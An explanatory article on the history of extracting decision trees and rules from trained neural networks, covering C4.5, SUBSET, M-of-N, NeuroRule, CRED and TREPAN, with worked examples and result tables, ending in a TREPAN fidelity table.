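# Converting Neural Networks into Decision Trees, from the 1990s to Deep Networks

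## Neural networks, decision trees and the aim of converting one into the other

Converting a neural network into a decision tree means building a tree of simple tests that gives the same or nearly the same answers as the trained network. The network encodes what it learned in training as numerical weights, often thousands of them, which people cannot read. A decision tree is more like a flow chart, which a person can follow from top to bottom. Researchers published the first method for extracting rules from a network in 1988, and many more followed in the 1990s, when most networks were small. Conversion methods for networks with many layers came much later.

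### What a network computes

A feedforward network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and adds a constant, the bias:

net = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A transfer function then turns this sum into the unit's activation, the number that the unit passes on. The usual choice in the 1990s was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−net)), which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. A sum of −4 gives 0.02, a sum of 0 gives 0.5 and a sum of 4 gives 0.98, so the unit behaves much like a switch except near zero. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, whose activation is max(0, net), which is zero for a negative sum and the sum itself otherwise. Unlike the sigmoid, which is not linear over any interval, the ReLU is linear on either side of zero.

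The input layer holds the features of a case, such as a patient's age and cholesterol, and the output layer gives the prediction. Any layer in between is a hidden layer. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of two sigmoid units computes

h₁ = s(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + b₁)
h₂ = s(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + b₂)
y = s(v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + c)

where s is the sigmoid, and it might predict "disease" whenever y exceeds 0.5. Without the hidden units the network could separate the two classes only by a straight line. The hidden units turn the inputs into new quantities, and a straight line drawn through those can correspond to a curved boundary among the original inputs.

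A single unit is sometimes easy to interpret from its weights and bias. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), still a good introduction to the field, gives the example of a unit with five yes/no inputs, weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a bias of −9. The unit is on when the sum of the bias and the weights of its true inputs is above zero. This happens exactly when at least one of three rules holds: x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all true; x₁ and x₂ are true and x₅ is false; or x₁ and x₃ are true and x₅ is false. For the second rule, the sum is 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and neither x₃ nor x₄ can lower it.

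Every network with yes/no inputs and a fixed set of classes has some exact set of rules like this, because there are only finitely many combinations of input values. But thirty inputs already allow over a billion combinations, and the set of rules may be large. Craven lists further obstacles to reading the weights directly. The effect of one input can depend on the values of others, and can even change direction. Hidden units rarely represent anything with a name in the problem domain, since a meaningful feature is often spread over many units and each unit contributes to several features.

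### How a decision tree works and how C4.5 grows one

A decision tree has a test at each internal node and a class at each leaf. To classify a case, one starts at the root and follows the branch that matches each test's outcome until reaching a leaf, whose class is the answer.

The tree-growing program C4.5, which Ross Quinlan published in 1993, recurs throughout this literature. It starts with all the training cases at the root, selects a test, divides the cases by its outcomes and repeats the procedure on each subset. Quinlan describes the candidate tests in *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5*. For an input with named values, the test has one branch per value. For a numerical input, the test has the form "A ≤ t", and C4.5 tries a threshold t midway between each pair of neighbouring values in the cases being divided. Each of these tests uses one input and is called an axis-parallel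 split. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several inputs with a threshold, as a network's unit does.

To rank the candidates, C4.5 measures how mixed the classes are. If a share pⱼ of the cases in a set D belongs to class j, then

Info(D) = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

Info(D) is 1 bit when D contains two equally common classes and 0 when all cases belong to one class. The gain of a test is Info(D) minus the average Info of the subsets it produces, weighted by their sizes.

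Suppose ten patients, five of them with heart disease, all have different cholesterol values. This gives nine candidate thresholds. Suppose a threshold of 200 puts three healthy patients on the low side and the other two, with all five ill patients, on the high side. The low side has an Info of 0 and the high side has an Info of 0.863, so the gain is 1 − 0.7 × 0.863 = 0.396 bits.

Choosing tests by gain alone favours those with many outcomes. A test on the patients' record numbers would put each patient in a separate subset and gain the full bit, but it could not classify a new patient. C4.5 therefore divides the gain by the split information, which is the entropy formula applied to the sizes of the subsets instead of the classes. The split information is 0.881 bits for the cholesterol test, so its gain ratio is 0.396/0.881 = 0.45. For the record numbers it is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, so the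 ratio is only 0.30. C4.5 selects the test with the highest gain ratio among those whose gain is at least average.

Numerical inputs still had an unfair advantage under this scheme because the program could choose among many thresholds for each one. Quinlan corrected for this by subtracting log₂(N − 1)/|D| bits from the gain, where N is the number of distinct values and |D| the number of cases. In the example, the correction is 0.32 bits, most of the test's gain. On twenty data sets, the revised program's error rates were 4% lower on average and its trees 12% smaller. The correction also matters for network conversion because a hidden unit's activation is numerical and can take a different value for every case.

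A branch stops growing when its cases all belong to one class, when no test has any gain, or when no test puts the required minimum number of cases in at least two subsets. C4.5 then prunes the tree, replacing an internal node with a leaf or one of the node's own branches if the error on the training cases stays within a confidence interval around the old error. The default confidence limit is 25%, according to the lecture slides *What Is C4.5?*. Pruning can add a few mistakes on the training cases, but it makes the tree smaller and often better at predicting new cases.

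Each path from the root to a leaf reads as an if-then rule, with the tests along the way joined by "and". Suppose that the two healthy patients with high cholesterol are the only ones of the ten whose electrocardiogram (ECG) is normal. A second split on the ECG then finishes the tree, which amounts to three rules:

- If cholesterol is at most 200, then healthy.
- If cholesterol is above 200 and the ECG is normal, then healthy.
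- If cholesterol is above 200 and the ECG is abnormal, then disease.

A term is one condition in such a rule, or one test in the tree. Exactly one rule applies to each patient, because the branches at a node exclude each other.

### Why researchers wanted the conversion

In the 1990s, the reason for extracting a tree from a network, instead of growing one directly from the data, was that the network often predicted better. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, compared networks that had at most one hidden layer with the tree-growing algorithm C4.5 on four data sets. On 303 heart-disease patients, the networks classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and C4.5 71.0%. The gap was smaller for recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (90.6% against 84.4%), for recognising DNA regions that code for proteins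 (94.1% against 90.3%) and for predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes (92.2% against 89.2%). All four differences were statistically significant. However, four data sets are too few to establish a general rule, and Craven and Shavlik had removed the feature "physician-fee-freeze" from the voting data to make the problem harder. Craven also stresses that no learning method is best for every problem. But where a network is more accurate, a tree grown from the raw data gives up accuracy for readability, and an extracted tree might keep some of both.

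Medicine was the standard example of why a model should be readable. A physician will want to know how a system reaches a diagnosis before trusting it. A readable model may also reveal a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, reported that critics often faulted networks for being hard to understand, despite their success in applications. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, warned that trained networks might never realise their full potential without some capacity for explanation.

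Craven defined the task as taking a trained network and its training data and producing a description that people can understand and that closely approximates the network's predictions. These two requirements can conflict.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of examples on which the extracted tree gives the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which an answer is correct. Craven and Shavlik measured both on test examples held back from training. With two classes, a single patient can fall into any of four situations:

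| True class | Network's answer | Tree's answer | Counts towards fidelity | Counts towards the tree's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Disease | Disease | Yes | Yes |
| Disease | Healthy | Healthy | Yes | No |
| Healthy | Healthy | Disease | No | No |
| Healthy | Disease | Healthy | No | Yes |

In the second row the tree reproduces the network's mistake. This is a success if the aim is to find out what the network does, and it may be the most useful row, since the path through the tree shows which conditions lead to the error. In the last row the tree classifies the patient correctly but fails to reproduce the network's output. A tree with 100% fidelity has exactly the network's accuracy. Below 100%, the two accuracies can differ by at most the share of cases on which the tree and the network disagree. For example, a tree that agrees with a 90% accurate network on 95% of cases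 is between 85% and 95% accurate.

Readability is hard to measure directly, so researchers measure size instead. Craven and Shavlik counted a tree's internal nodes and also the symbols in its tests, so that a test listing five conditions counted as five. For rule sets, the usual measures are the number of rules and the number of terms per rule. These counts are crude, because even a small tree is unreadable if its inputs mean nothing to the reader.

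Fidelity is easy to achieve if there is no limit on size. A list of all the network's operations and parameters would be unusable, but it is already a perfectly complete explanation, as Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of methods for interpreting machine-learning models.

### Looking inside the network or only querying it

Andrews and colleagues also gave the field its standard classification. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a systematic review of 89 papers, lists its five dimensions: the form of the rules, how the method uses the network's internals, what it requires of the network's architecture and training, the quality of the rules, and the computation needed to extract them. Later surveys have mostly sorted methods by how they use the network's internals.

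A decompositional method looks inside the network and describes it piece by piece. Craven illustrates this with a network of three hidden units. The output unit y is on if h₁, h₂ or h₃ is on. Hidden unit h₁ is on if x₁ and x₂ are true, h₂ is on if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, and h₃ is on if x₅ is true. Substituting the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rule describes y in terms of the inputs alone: y is on if x₁ and x₂ are true, if x₂, x₃ and x₄ are true, or if x₅ is true. This substitution is quick when the rules are simple and there is only one hidden layer.

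A query-based method, called "pedagogical" in the literature, feeds the network chosen inputs, records its outputs and fits a tree or rules to them. It doesn't use the network's weights, so it works on any network or other classifier. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, considered this the more promising approach for deep networks because the number of hidden layers does not affect it. But the tree is based on only a sample of the network's behaviour.

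Mixed methods, called "eclectic" in the literature, use some knowledge of the network's internals but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs. The categories are not sharply separated. Gilpin and colleagues class Thrun's validity interval analysis as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues class it as eclectic. The method tests a proposed rule by using the weights to work out what range of activations each unit can have when the rule's conditions hold. Because it needs the weights, "eclectic" is the better label.

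### A short timeline

- 1988: Saito and Nakano publish a search for if-then rules in a network for medical diagnosis, the first rule-extraction method.
- 1991–1993: Fu, Gallant, and Towell and Shavlik develop decompositional methods that derive rules from the weights of each unit.
- 1993: Quinlan publishes C4.5.
- 1995: Craven and Shavlik present TREPAN, which grows a tree by querying a network, at the NIPS conference in Denver in November. The survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle appears in December.
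- 1999: Schmitz, Aldrich and Gouws publish ANN-DT, another query-based tree method.
- 2001: Sato and Tsukimoto publish CRED, which reads trees off a single hidden layer.
- 2016: DeepRED extends CRED to networks with several hidden layers.

Some works date TREPAN to 1996, as Craven and Shavlik do on their own publication page.

Surveys tend to simplify this history. Gilpin and colleagues write that efforts to decompose networks into decision trees "have recently extended work from the 1990s", which dealt with shallow networks, to deep ones. Their example is DeepRED, which extends CRED, a method from 2001. TREPAN and ANN-DT date from the 1990s, but they query the network instead of decomposing it. The decompositional methods of that decade mostly produced rules. In the catalogue of El Mekkaoui and colleagues, CRED is the earliest decompositional method that works with decision trees.

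## Reading a tree off a single hidden layer

With one hidden layer, a decompositional method needs only one round of substitution, so most of the work is describing each unit well. The earliest methods searched a unit's weights for combinations of inputs that would switch it on. Later methods recorded the unit's activations on the training data, and in 2001 CRED grew C4.5 trees from them.

### Searching for inputs that switch a unit on

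*Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets* (Fu, 1991) introduced KT (Knowledgetron). For each unit, KT searches for sets of incoming links whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold (its bias with the sign reversed) and turns each set into a rule. It also finds "disconfirming" rules, which give conditions that count against a conclusion. Fu reported success in using KT to detect wind shear, a sudden change of wind that endangers aircraft, from infrared sensor data.

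Towell and Shavlik (1993) describe this kind of search in detail in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, using their own version, SUBSET. SUBSET treats positive and negative weights separately. Activations lie between 0 and 1, so a link with a positive weight can only help switch the unit on, and one with a negative weight can only hinder it.

Craven's example unit has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, so its threshold is 9. No single positive weight exceeds the threshold. Among the pairs, x₁ with x₂ and x₁ with x₃ each give 10, but x₂ with x₃ gives only 8. All three together give 14. SUBSET then checks whether the negative weights could bring any of the successful sums back below the threshold. The two pairs exceed it by only 1, which the −4 from x₅ would cancel, so their rules must also require x₅ to be false. The set of three exceeds it by 5, so its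 rule does not need to include x₅. Craven gives these three rules for the unit.

Searching every set of links is impractical because a unit with n incoming links has 2ⁿ subsets of them. One of the networks that Towell and Shavlik studied had 228 inputs, so a unit that receives them all has about 4 × 10⁶⁸ subsets. Every practical version therefore limited the search. According to Duch's online overview, *Neural methods of knowledge extraction*, Saito and Nakano capped the number of conditions in a rule and used only conditions that occurred in the training set, while Fu restricted the depth of the search and used the weights to narrow it. Towell and Shavlik objected to a fixed cap on conditions, because a cap that suits one problem may not suit another and some rules need many conditions. They limited the number of rules instead.

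Even a perfect search would not help when a unit needs a large number of rules. Suppose a unit has 20 yes/no inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a threshold of 9.5. It is on whenever at least ten inputs are true. Each of the 184,756 ways to choose ten inputs out of twenty is a separate rule, and none is redundant.

### Counting conditions instead of listing them

Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's lists often had an underlying pattern of this kind, in which any M of N conditions are enough. The unit with 20 equal weights needs only one such rule, "at least 10 of these 20". If "x₅ is false" counts as a condition of weight 4, the three rules for Craven's unit also reduce to one: x₁ is true, and so are at least two of x₂, x₃ and "x₅ is false".

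Their M-of-N method looks for such rules directly, in six steps:

1. Sort the links into each unit into groups of similar weight, joining the two closest groups again and again until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Discard groups that make no difference. The method first discards those that could never decide whether the unit is on, and then those that never did so on any training example.
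4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases, with a steeper sigmoid that comes closer to a step.
5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true conditions with a threshold.
6. Replace the weighted count by plain M-of-N rules, unless this takes more than five of them.

In one of their examples, a unit has seven incoming links, which fall into a group of four with an average weight of 1.1 and a group of three with an average of 6.1. The four weak links contribute at most 4.4. One strong link with all the weak ones gives 10.5, and two strong links alone give 12.2. For any threshold between 10.5 and 12.2, the weak links never matter, and the rule is "2 of 3". When two groups remain, the last step is more complicated. For example, a unit might be on if 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10.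 This becomes three rules: two of the first group; one of the first group and two of the second; or all of X, Y and Z.

SUBSET's running time grows exponentially with the number of links into a unit, whereas Towell and Shavlik estimate that M-of-N's grows roughly with the cube of that number. They could not give an exact figure because M-of-N's fourth step involves retraining.

They tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, using 53 promoters and 53 other DNA sequences. The second was to recognise splice junctions, the boundaries of the stretches of DNA that a cell removes before making a protein, using 1,000 sequences. On the promoters, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks, and significantly more accurate than C4.5, SUBSET and two programs that, like the networks, started from biologists' rules. On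 the splice junctions, M-of-N, C4.5 and the networks did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse.

For fidelity, Towell and Shavlik used the training examples, which is a weaker test than the held-back examples that Craven and Shavlik later used. They also separated the cases that the network got right from those it got wrong:

| Problem | Method | Agreement with the network | Where the network is right | Where the network is wrong |
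|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The figures in the last row cannot all come from the same average, since an overall rate cannot exceed both of its parts.) The last column is worrying because the rules reproduced less than half of the networks' errors on the training examples, so they would reveal little about why a network fails. The networks erred on only a few per cent of those examples, however, so this column is based on few cases.

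SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions for the promoters and 364 rules with 1,072 conditions for the splice junctions. The biologists' original sets had 14 rules for the promoters and 21 for the splice junctions. M-of-N produced fewer rules than these sets, with about as many conditions. Towell and Shavlik called M-of-N's promoter rules "somewhat murky" but far more readable than the network's 3,000 links.

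These results come from networks unusually well suited to rule extraction. Towell and Shavlik had built each network from the biologists' rules, with a hidden unit for each intermediate conclusion, and had then trained it on examples. They assumed that training leaves the meaning of these units largely intact, and found that it usually did, so they could label the extracted rules. The promoter network had more than one level of hidden units, but its rules could refer to the intermediate conclusions by name and didn't have to be rewritten in terms of the inputs. An ordinary network starts from random weights, and its hidden units have no names. Towell and Shavlik considered extraction from arbitrary networks extremely difficult.

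### The assumption that a hidden unit is a switch

KT and M-of-N both treat a hidden unit as fully on or fully off. If its activation is 0 or 1, each outgoing link contributes its whole weight or nothing, so the search for rules only has to add up weights. Towell and Shavlik wrote that most methods of extracting rules rely on this assumption. They did not think it very restrictive, because a small change to the sigmoid makes it close to a step function.

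Treating hidden units as switches can fail in an unmodified network. Suppose an output unit has a bias of −5 and receives input from two hidden units, each with a weight of 6. The resulting rule is "on if either hidden unit is on". If both hidden units have an activation of 0.45, both count as off under the rule, so the output unit should be off too. But its net input is 5.4 − 5 = 0.4, which gives it an activation of 0.6. The rule is wrong because two half-active units together contribute nearly as much as one fully active unit.

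Some researchers trained the network so that the assumption would hold. Setiono and Liu's *NeuroLinear* describes a method by Blassig that restricts every weight to −6, 0 or 6 and every bias to −3 or 3. With yes/no inputs, the sum in a hidden unit is then always at least 3 away from zero, so its activation is always below 0.05 or above 0.95. Ishikawa's method, described in Duch's overview, adds a penalty during training for each hidden unit's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Neither method works on a network that somebody else has already trained.

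### Sorting activations into a few levels

Setiono and Liu instead observed that one can usually replace a hidden unit's continuous activations with a small number of discrete values, not necessarily two, without losing accuracy. Lu, Setiono and Liu (1995) applied the idea to data mining in *NeuroRule* and worked through a full example.

The data described 1,000 invented people by nine attributes, including age, salary and commission. Group A consisted of people under 40 with salaries from 50,000 to 100,000, people aged 40 to 59 with salaries from 75,000 to 125,000, and people aged 60 and over with salaries from 25,000 to 75,000. Everyone else was in Group B. Lu and colleagues converted the attributes into 86 yes/no inputs, such as "salary is at least 100,000", and trained a network with four hidden units. The training penalised large weights. They then repeatedly removed the links with the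 least influence and retrained the network, as long as accuracy stayed above 90%. This left 17 of the 386 links they had counted at the start, connecting seven inputs and three hidden units. The pruned network still classified 96.3% of the training cases correctly.

The next step was to discretise the activations, which lie between −1 and 1 because this network's hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent instead of the sigmoid. The procedure takes the training cases one at a time. If a case's activation is within a set distance of an existing cluster, it joins the nearest one, and otherwise it starts a new cluster. The average of each cluster then replaces the activations in it. If the network's accuracy drops too far, the procedure starts again with a smaller distance. Here a distance of 0.6 was small enough, and it gave the values −1, 0 and 1 for the first hidden unit, 0 and 1 for the second,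 and −1, 0.24 and 1 for the third.

This leaves only 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations, and Lu and colleagues computed the network's output for each. Five of them lead to Group A, and three rules cover these five. The table of outputs in *NeuroRule* also shows that two values would not be enough for the third unit, because rounding 0.24 to either −1 or 1 would change an answer. When the first unit is at −1 and the second at 0, a value of 0.24 in the third leads to Group A, as −1 does. When the second is at 1 instead, 0.24 leads to Group B, as 1 does.

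The simplest of the three rules assigns a person to Group A if the second unit is at 0 and the third at −1. What remains is to find out which inputs produce these values. After pruning, each hidden unit has at most five inputs, so one can try all the combinations. The second unit is at 0 if the salary is below 100,000 and the age below 40. The third is at −1 if there is no commission, or if the salary is at least 25,000 and the age at least 60. Substitution gives two rules, one for each way of bringing the third unit to −1. The second of them requires an age below 40 and an age of at least 60, so it can never apply. The other reads:

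If salary is below 100,000, age is below 40 and there is no commission, then Group A.

In these data only people earning 75,000 or more have no commission, so the rule picks out people under 40 who earn between 75,000 and 100,000. This is a correct part of the definition of Group A, although the rule uses commission to set the lower salary limit. The rule is faithful to the network, which had learned to use commission in this way.

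In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (1995), Setiono and Liu compared their extracted rules with decision trees grown from the data and found them similar in accuracy and number. But the last step depends on each hidden unit having few inputs, all of them yes/no. In *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (1997), Setiono trained a small new network for each unit that had too many inputs. Each new network had its own hidden layer and one output for each discrete value of the original unit. If the new hidden units still had too many inputs, he split them the same way.

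*NeuroLinear* avoids converting the inputs to yes/no values. Each discrete level of a hidden unit corresponds to an interval of activations. Because the hyperbolic tangent always increases, that interval corresponds to an interval of the unit's weighted sum, so a condition on the unit translates directly into an oblique split. Setiono and Liu applied the method to the 297 heart patients in the Cleveland data who had no missing values. The pruned network had two hidden units and ten links, and was 86.1% accurate on the training cases and 80.0% accurate on the tenth of the patients held back for testing. The extracted rules matched the network's accuracy on both sets.

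One of the resulting rules applies to men with non-anginal chest pain whose other yes/no inputs to the network are zero. It predicts no heart disease if resting blood pressure plus 21.87 times the ST depression, a change that exercise causes in the ECG, is at most 124.97. Rules in this format are compact but easy to misread. For women with all the yes/no inputs at zero, the published rule predicts no disease if the same sum is at most 90.07. The lowest blood pressure in the data is 94, so this condition never holds and the rules predict disease for every such woman.

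### CRED: trees at both stages

All these methods produced rules. Researchers gradually began using decision trees once they were working with recorded activations, because C4.5 can grow a tree from a table of activations and classes. Setiono and Leow (2000), in *FERNN*, used a tree over the hidden units to find which ones matter. The extraction can ignore any unit that C4.5 never selects for a test. For the remaining units, FERNN identifies the inputs with large weights and writes rules in terms of those inputs, without the repeated retraining that pruning had required.

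CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, relies on trees throughout. Its full name is Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction. Tsukimoto had earlier worked on the weights, and *Extracting Propositions from Trained Neural Networks* (1997) presents his way of approximating each unit by a logical formula in polynomial instead of exponential time. CRED makes no such approximation, as it uses only the activations. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, who later extended it to deeper networks, describe the procedure as follows:

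1. Feed the training cases through the network and record each hidden unit's activation and the network's answer.
2. Use C4.5 to grow a tree that predicts the answer from the activations, and read off the rules for the class of interest.
3. For every term in these rules, such as "h₂ > 0.5", mark each training case according to whether the term is true, and grow another C4.5 tree that predicts this from the inputs.
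4. Substitute the rules from the second set of trees for the terms in the first, and merge the results.

Hidden units no longer need to be either on or off, because C4.5 chooses the thresholds. It can use several thresholds for the same unit, and each one then gets its own tree in the third step. The inputs don't have to be yes/no either, because C4.5 accepts both numbers and named values.

*Rule reduction over numerical attributes in decision trees using multilayer perceptron*, also published in 2001, takes linear tests from a trained network and grows a decision tree that uses them as oblique splits. CRED uses trees to describe the hidden units as well.

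### The published example, worked to the end

Zilke and colleagues reproduce an example from the original CRED paper. The first tree describes the output in terms of two hidden units:

- h₂ ≤ 0.5: class 2
- h₂ > 0.5:
  - h₁ ≤ 0.6: class 1
  - h₁ > 0.6: class 2

Class 1 has a single rule: h₂ is above 0.5 and h₁ is at most 0.6. It contains two terms, so CRED grows two more trees. The published one, for h₂, uses a numerical input i₀ and an input i₁ with the possible values a, b and c:

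- i₀ > 0.5: h₂ > 0.5
- i₀ ≤ 0.5:
  - i₁ = a: h₂ > 0.5
  - i₁ = b: h₂ > 0.5
  - i₁ = c: h₂ ≤ 0.5

The published example stops here. To complete it, suppose that C4.5 grows the following tree for h₁, which is invented for illustration:

- i₀ ≤ 0.3: h₁ ≤ 0.6
- i₀ > 0.3:
  - i₁ = a: h₁ > 0.6
  - i₁ = b: h₁ ≤ 0.6
  - i₁ = c: h₁ > 0.6

Three paths lead to "h₂ > 0.5" and two lead to "h₁ ≤ 0.6". Substitution combines each of the three with each of the two:

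| Path to h₂ > 0.5 | Path to h₁ ≤ 0.6 | Combined rule for class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| i₀ > 0.5 | i₀ ≤ 0.3 | Impossible |
| i₀ > 0.5 | i₀ > 0.3 and i₁ = b | i₀ > 0.5 and i₁ = b |
| i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = a | i₀ ≤ 0.3 | i₀ ≤ 0.3 and i₁ = a |
| i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = a | i₀ > 0.3 and i₁ = b | Impossible |
| i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b | i₀ ≤ 0.3 | i₀ ≤ 0.3 and i₁ = b |
| i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b | i₀ > 0.3 and i₁ = b | 0.3 < i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = b |

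Two combinations contain contradictory terms and can be removed. Some terms in the others are redundant, such as "i₀ > 0.3" alongside "i₀ > 0.5". Four rules remain, and at most one of them applies to any case. A person can shorten them further because the three rules with i₁ = b together cover every value of i₀. Class 1 therefore consists of all cases with i₁ = b, and those with i₁ = a and i₀ at most 0.3.

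The result is a list of rules, but one can also join the trees themselves into a single decision tree over the inputs. The joined tree starts with the tree for h₂, whose "h₂ ≤ 0.5" leaf is labeled class 2. A copy of the tree for h₁ replaces each of the other three leaves, and the leaves of each copy are labeled class 1 or class 2. The joined tree has 13 leaves before removing branches that no case can reach.

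Both forms can grow quickly because the number of combinations for one rule is the product of the number of paths for each term. A rule with five terms and four paths per term has 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations to check, and a second hidden layer would multiply that number again.

Errors also accumulate, because each tree fits the training cases only approximately. Suppose the first tree disagrees with the network on 3% of the training cases, and the trees for h₁ and h₂ are each wrong about their term on 4%. The combined rules can be wrong only where at least one of the three trees is wrong, so they disagree with the network on at most 3 + 4 + 4 = 11% of the training cases. This bound is not guaranteed to hold on new cases.

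## Growing a tree by querying the network

CRED has to describe the hidden units before it can describe the network, which increases the number of combined rules. A query-based method skips this step by using the network only to label examples. A tree-growing algorithm then learns from these examples as it would from ordinary data, with no substitution at the end. The best-known method of this kind is TREPAN, which, according to Craven, stands for "trees parroting networks".

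### How TREPAN grows a tree

Ordinary tree growing runs short of data. Each split divides the cases, so C4.5 has to choose the tests near the bottom of a tree from only a few of them. If 303 heart patients spread evenly over a tree, each node four levels below the root receives about 19. TREPAN avoids this shortage because the network can label any number of new inputs. Craven and Shavlik call the network in this role an oracle. The procedure is as follows:

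1. Run the network on the training cases and replace each case's true class with the network's answer.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Select the leaf where a split could improve fidelity the most.
4. If too few training cases reach this leaf, generate artificial inputs that would reach it, and label them with the network.
5. Choose a test using all these examples, and add a new leaf for each outcome.
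6. Check whether each new leaf covers only one class. If it does, never split it.
7. Return to step 3, until there is nothing left to split or the tree reaches its size limit.

The artificial inputs should resemble real ones, so TREPAN estimates how each feature is distributed in the training data. For a feature with named values, it uses the observed frequencies. For a numerical feature, it centres a narrow bell curve on each observed value and averages the curves. It then draws a value for each feature separately, within the limits set by the tests higher up in the tree.

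In Craven's example, an input reaches a certain node only if x₁ is above 0.4 and either x₁ is below 0.6 or x₂ is true, or both. Suppose that x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that x₂ is true half the time. TREPAN first restricts x₁ to values above 0.4, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that it is below 0.6. It then picks one of the two remaining conditions to enforce, in proportion to their probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so it picks the condition on x₁ with probability 2/5 and the condition on x₂ with probability 3/5. If it picks the condition on x₂, it sets x₂ to true and gives x₁ a random value between 0.4 and 1, such as 0.65.

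Craven states that this procedure reproduces the joint distribution of the features under the constraints, but here it only approximates that distribution. Both conditions hold for 2/5 × 1/2 + 3/5 × 1/3 = 40% of the inputs that TREPAN generates. Drawing x₁ and x₂ freely and keeping only the inputs that reach the node would give 25%.

### Choosing which leaf to split

C4.5 can split its leaves in any order, because it keeps going until every branch is finished. TREPAN usually stops earlier, so the order matters. It gives each leaf n the score

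f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the share of those for which the leaf's class matches the network's answer. The score is therefore the share of all inputs on which the tree and the network disagree at this leaf. Suppose a small tree for heart disease has three leaves:

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Score |
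|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.045 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.009 |

The scores add up to 0.074, so the tree's estimated fidelity is 92.6%. TREPAN splits B, although B receives the fewest inputs. Of every 1,000 inputs, 150 reach B, and the network predicts disease for 105 of these and no disease for 45. Suppose the best test sends 100 of the 150 inputs to one side, where the network predicts disease for 98, and 50 to the other, where it predicts disease for 7. The new leaves' predictions differ from the network's on 2 and 7 inputs, compared with 45 for B before the split. The tree's estimated fidelity rises to 96.2%, and A now has the highest score.

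### Searching for m-of-n tests

To choose a test, TREPAN first finds the best test on a single feature, using C4.5's gain ratio. It then tries to build this into an m-of-n test, the kind Towell and Shavlik had used in rules. It adds one condition at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. This search comes from ID2-of-3, a tree-growing program that Murphy and Pazzani published in 1991.

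For example, suppose a network answers "yes" whenever at least two of three yes/no inputs are true, and that all eight combinations are equally common. A test on x₁ alone has a gain ratio of 0.19. Adding x₂ without changing m gives "at least 1 of x₁ and x₂", with a gain ratio of 0.38. Adding x₃ and raising m gives "at least 2 of x₁, x₂ and x₃", which separates the classes perfectly and has a gain ratio of 1. A tree with single-feature tests would need five internal nodes to do the same.

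TREPAN does not use the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. If it did, generating an input that satisfies every test leading to a lower node could be a hard logical problem.

### Stopping

TREPAN has two stopping rules. One applies to a single node, which remains a leaf if it almost certainly covers only one class. More precisely, TREPAN keeps querying the network until the probability that the most common class makes up less than 1 − ε of the inputs at the node is below δ. If every answer so far has been the same, Craven shows that the number of answers needed is

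z²(1 − ε)/ε

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 51.4, so 52 identical answers are enough.

The other rule limits the number of internal nodes in the whole tree. The user sets this limit according to how large a tree a person can read. After growing the tree, TREPAN replaces any subtree whose leaves all predict the same class with a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

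### How faithful the extracted trees were

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on the four data sets for which networks had been more accurate than C4.5. These ranged from 303 heart patients with 13 features to 20,000 DNA sequences with 64 features. The networks had at most one hidden layer, with up to 40 units. TREPAN used at least 1,000 examples to choose each split, and its trees could have at most 15 internal nodes. The results are averages over test examples held back from training:

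| Data set | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, TREPAN (C4.5) | Conditions, TREPAN (C4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 (17.5) | 20.8 (17.5) |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 (11.2) | 23.8 (11.2) |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 (155.0) | 36.0 (155.0) |
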